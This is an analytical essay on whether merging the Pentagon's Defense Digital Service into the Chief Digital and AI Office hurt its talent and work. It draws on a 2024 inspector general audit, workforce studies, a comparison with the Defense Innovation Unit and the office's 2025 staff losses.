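Radha Plumb, then the CDAO chief, defended the merger on similar grounds in July 2024 at an event at CSIS, a Washington think tank. She described DDS as a digital SWAT team and one of several "pockets of excellence" that could learn from each other (CSIS transcript, *AI Transformation at the DOD*, 2024). She said common policies would let them deliver things that separate offices could not, but she gave no example involving DDS.

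Her predecessor, Craig Martell, gave more detail about talent in *Statement for the Record*, his testimony to a House subcommittee (Martell, 2024). He testified that the CDAO had sent the Pentagon's personnel office a memo to establish itself as manager of the digital workforce. It had also started labeling existing jobs in data, AI and software so that the department could find the people who held them, and had engaged with more than 15,000 students across all 50 states. DDS could hardly have done this alone, so the merged office had a larger role in recruitment than Hicks gave it in 2022. But Martell did not report how many students the Pentagon hired, or whether any experienced engineers joined as a result.

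Englund estimates that about a third of DDS staff went on to leadership roles, which is a good reason not to count every departure as a loss. An engineer who moves from DDS to the Department of Homeland Security still works for the public. But the estimate does little to justify the merger, because DDS alumni were already taking jobs across government before the merger, when the team reported to the Secretary.

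The team kept producing technical work under the CDAO. Defense Digital Service's *Our Work* describes Axon, a system for adapting large language models to military subjects, and Combee, which lets people operate equipment such as a small robot in plain language. In May 2024 DDS ran a week-long hackathon with the Army and US Central Command on defending troops against attack drones. These projects make it unlikely that the merger had left DDS unable to do technical work by then. They don't show whether the team would have done more, or kept more people, if it had stayed independent.

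### What the 2024 audit supports

The best evidence for closer supervision comes from a May 2024 audit by the DoD Office of Inspector General. Two former DDS directors had signed three waivers on their own authority, all before the merger. The waivers set aside cybersecurity requirements so that staff could use outside cloud services and collaboration software for sensitive but unclassified information. The Pentagon had not authorized several of these tools for that purpose, and had not authorized some of them at all. DDS's lawyer told the auditors that precedent had in effect established the directors' power to sign the waivers.

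The Secretary's office had no effective controls to prevent this. A Secretary can overrule almost anyone in the Pentagon but has little time to check which software a few dozen engineers are using. A CDAO chief with cybersecurity staff is better placed to check, which is a strong argument for putting a supervisor between DDS and the Secretary, even if that slows some projects down.

The inspector general also examined a pilot project in which DDS transferred 174 million of the department's internet addresses to a contractor. But it concluded that the transfer did not break Pentagon policy, because the DDS charter gave the director broad authority over such work.

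The merger was slow to fix the problem. The CDAO appointed an official to assess and authorize its technology in September 2023, almost 20 months after the office began work. DDS was still using unauthorized software and cloud services when the auditors finished their report, which warned that sharing these tools with other parts of the CDAO increased the risk. By March 2024, according to Martell, a new CDAO cybersecurity office had issued 11 authorizations in four months. That suggests supervised authorization could also be fairly quick, although none of the programs he listed was a DDS project.

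The auditors also tried to judge whether the team's work had succeeded. They reviewed ten engagements from an initial list of 92. Five had met their purpose. For the other five, DDS lacked records showing what it had done or what resulted. The success rate in the sample could therefore be between 50% and 100%.

Turnover directly affected that result. For some of the unproven engagements, the project managers had left DDS. In one case the team could produce only its final report, and the office it had advised could find no records and no one with direct knowledge of the work. DDS also had incomplete records for some of the five proven successes, but the people who had done the work still worked for the department and could explain it, and the offices they had helped confirmed their accounts.

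DDS had kept its files in shared folders and group messages, and some older material had disappeared. It did not review any of the ten engagements when they ended to record what had gone well or badly. When an engineer left, the team could therefore lose the only good account of a project. Better records would have made the same turnover less damaging, whoever supervised DDS. The CDAO agreed to improve DDS's record-keeping and told the auditors that the team now wrote a report after every project.

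These findings do not measure the effect of the merger. All 92 engagements began before Hicks ordered it, so the auditors had no later group to compare them with. They also did not choose the ten at random, and cautioned that the results could not be generalized to the rest. A second audit of newer projects could also mislead, because if DDS kept better records under the CDAO, auditors could confirm more successes even if the work had not improved.

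### Two studies of digital talent

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the research organization MITRE looked at talent more directly in *DOD’s Emerging Digital Workforce* (Gehlhaus, Hodge and Rotner, 2023). They interviewed more than 25 people from 16 organizations in the military services between October and December 2022, a few months after the CDAO became fully operational.

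The interviews give some support to the idea that technologists are more likely to stay when they have a powerful protector. Interviewees repeatedly described losing senior leaders who had championed digital projects, and these losses often led to further departures. In one account, a champion moved on and the replacement changed the project's scope to suit new priorities. Middle managers were another obstacle because they had little to gain from taking risks on new technology.

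One interviewee said surveys had shown that people stayed more for the work than for the money. In another group, poor access to data and computer systems was a major reason people wanted to leave. A larger office could ease that problem by improving the systems everyone uses, which fits both Englund's case for the merger and her critics' emphasis on removing obstacles.

The study does not examine DDS separately and mentions it only once, as an example of an established rapid response team. Many of the complaints came from people in a different kind of career. A military officer may give up promotion by staying in a technical job, while a DDS engineer expected to return to industry within four years. The services lost champions largely because they rotate people between posts, not because of a merger. By the time the study appeared, Gehlhaus had joined the CDAO on loan as a senior adviser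 on talent, although she did the research before joining.

In January 2024 the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Secretary of Defense, published *Building a DoD Data Economy*, a study based on conversations with almost 100 data leaders. The Board credited the CDAO with several achievements, including growth in registered users of the Advana data platform from 40,000 to 111,000, but also called the office "beset by challenges." Martell worked from the West Coast, which the Board considered a poor arrangement for someone who needed to influence the rest of the Pentagon. Existing guidance did not make clear what authority the CDAO had over data beyond the right to access it.

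Englund's claim that the CDAO had the power to change the department is weakened by the fact that, five months later, the Board was still asking the Deputy Secretary to clarify the office's responsibilities. The Board had also heard complaints that engineers lacked basic programming tools, and it urged the Pentagon to allow these tools on its systems. DDS directors had dealt with a similar problem by waiving the rules for their own team. The merger was supposed to lead to a legitimate solution for everyone, but the department had not yet provided one.

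The Board found that outside experts in government often lacked the authority and resources to be effective. It recommended stronger job protection and longer terms for one category, known as highly qualified experts. The recommendation for longer terms is an argument against very short appointments, which DDS had used since its founding. But the Board mentioned DDS only as one of the organizations that formed the CDAO, so its criticisms cannot show whether DDS engineers were worse off after the merger.

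### The Defense Innovation Unit moved the other way

In April 2023, ten months after declaring the CDAO fully operational, the Pentagon gave another small technology organization the direct access to the defense secretary that DDS had lost. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which Carter also founded in 2015, helps the military buy technology from commercial companies. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin named Doug Beck, an Apple vice president, as its director. DefenseScoop's *DIU recruits Apple's Doug Beck as new director* (2023) reported that the director would now answer directly to Austin instead of the under secretary for research and engineering. In its review of the year, DIU called the new reporting line "perhaps the most significant shift."

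Austin evidently thought direct access was useful for a team dealing with Silicon Valley. The decision also shows that the Pentagon had no general objection to small technology teams reporting to the Secretary. But DIU's experience is only weak evidence on whether DDS should have kept its own line to the Secretary.

DIU finds companies with useful products and arranges contracts with them, while DDS hired engineers to work on problems inside the department. Access to the Secretary might help DIU persuade the services to buy a product but make little difference to an engineer writing software. DIU had also performed well before the change. In fiscal 2022 it passed 17 projects to the rest of the department, with contracts worth up to $1.3 billion, according to the foreword to Beck's *DIU 3.0* (2024).

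At the same time, Austin approved a plan for DIU to concentrate on the military's most serious gaps, and Congress wrote the unit into law. Any later improvement could therefore have come from the new director, the new mission or the new legal status. Published accounts include no figures on whether engineers became more likely to join DIU or stay there.

Direct access to the Secretary did not guarantee stability at DIU either. Beck left abruptly in August 2025, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, became acting director. Michael said DIU would remain independent and keep reporting to the Secretary (Maher, 2025, *Pentagon tech chief says DIU will continue to report to SECDEF*).

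### Losses across the CDAO

By May 2025 the CDAO was losing people well beyond DDS. DefenseScoop's *CDAO’s future uncertain as slew of top leaders and tech staffers depart* listed among the departures the former heads of the CDAO's work on mission analytics, acquisition and advanced command and control, along with Jennifer Hay and her team. One official described the office as "clearly in crisis." A defense official replied that many of the personnel changes matched staff more closely to the office's functions, but the CDAO did not disclose how many employees had taken the administration's offers to leave.

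The CDAO also eliminated its technology directorate and chief technology officer position. The directorate had received more than $340 million in fiscal 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s AI office eliminates CTO directorate in pursuit of ‘efficiencies’*. A CDAO official said the effect on the mission was minimal because every other directorate had its own technical staff. That may be true, but the official would not explain where the employees and money had gone.

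The damage to Advana is easier to see. Defense One reported in August 2025 that the CDAO had lost nearly 60% of its workers, including two senior architects and supporting staff. Officials said the cuts had badly depleted the technical staff needed to upgrade the platform. "Literally, there's no one else to do it," one defense official said of the missing experts. Advana was already strained by more users than expected, and the CDAO had paused new development in June 2024 to strengthen it. The Pentagon had planned to address the problem through a contracting program worth up to $15 billion over ten years, but put the program on hold in July 2025. The Pentagon called claims of dysfunction unfounded.

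On 14 August 2025 the Deputy Secretary placed the whole CDAO under Michael, according to the office's *CDAO Re-alignment to USD(R&E) Accelerates AI Transformation at DoD* (2025). The stated aim was to speed up the department's adoption of AI. Some officials hoped that Michael would restore Advana's staff, while a former official feared that AI tools nearly ready for use would turn into a "science project." The move also added a level of management above anyone performing DDS's remaining functions, because the CDAO chief now reported to an under secretary.

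Little remained of DDS as a separate team. The notice on its old website refers to a "Defense Digital Service function" and says that the CDAO "continues to integrate and consolidate digital service functions." It does not say how many people do this work or whether the CDAO still recruits engineers from industry for short terms.

Douglas Matty became CDAO chief in April 2025 and left in December for a missile defense program. His deputy, Andrew Mapes, took over temporarily. In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (2026) announced that it and the CDAO would belong to a group of innovation organizations led by Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The head of the research and engineering office was again coordinating DIU's work, less than three years after Austin had separated DIU from that office.

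Michael said in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon AI chief departing to work on Golden Dome effort* that the CDAO had once had excitement around it and some great engineers, but "because it wasn't moving to capability, a lot of the good talent left." If he is right, slow results frustrated engineers, and a merger that added approvals could have contributed. But Michael was talking about the CDAO as a whole and did not mention the merger. He also arrived in May 2025, after DDS's staff had resigned, and said he knew the office's earlier history only from outside. He said high pay in the AI industry was making it hard to rebuild.

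The 2025 cuts make it very hard to isolate the merger's effect. The hiring freeze, the offers of paid resignation and the contract reductions came within a few months of each other, and any of them could have reduced the CDAO's staff even without a merger. Advana is an imperfect comparison because it went through the merger too. Digital teams elsewhere in government also lost people that year, so an independent DDS would probably have shrunk as well.

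The merger might still have made DDS more vulnerable. If it had already weakened recruitment, the team would have entered 2025 smaller and less able to absorb the cuts. Putting four organizations in one office also meant that leadership problems at the CDAO could affect all of them at once. A DDS headcount from December 2024 would help separate the merger's effect from that of the cuts, especially alongside figures for a similar team that had not merged. The more DDS had shrunk by then, the more plausible it would be that the merger was one of the causes.
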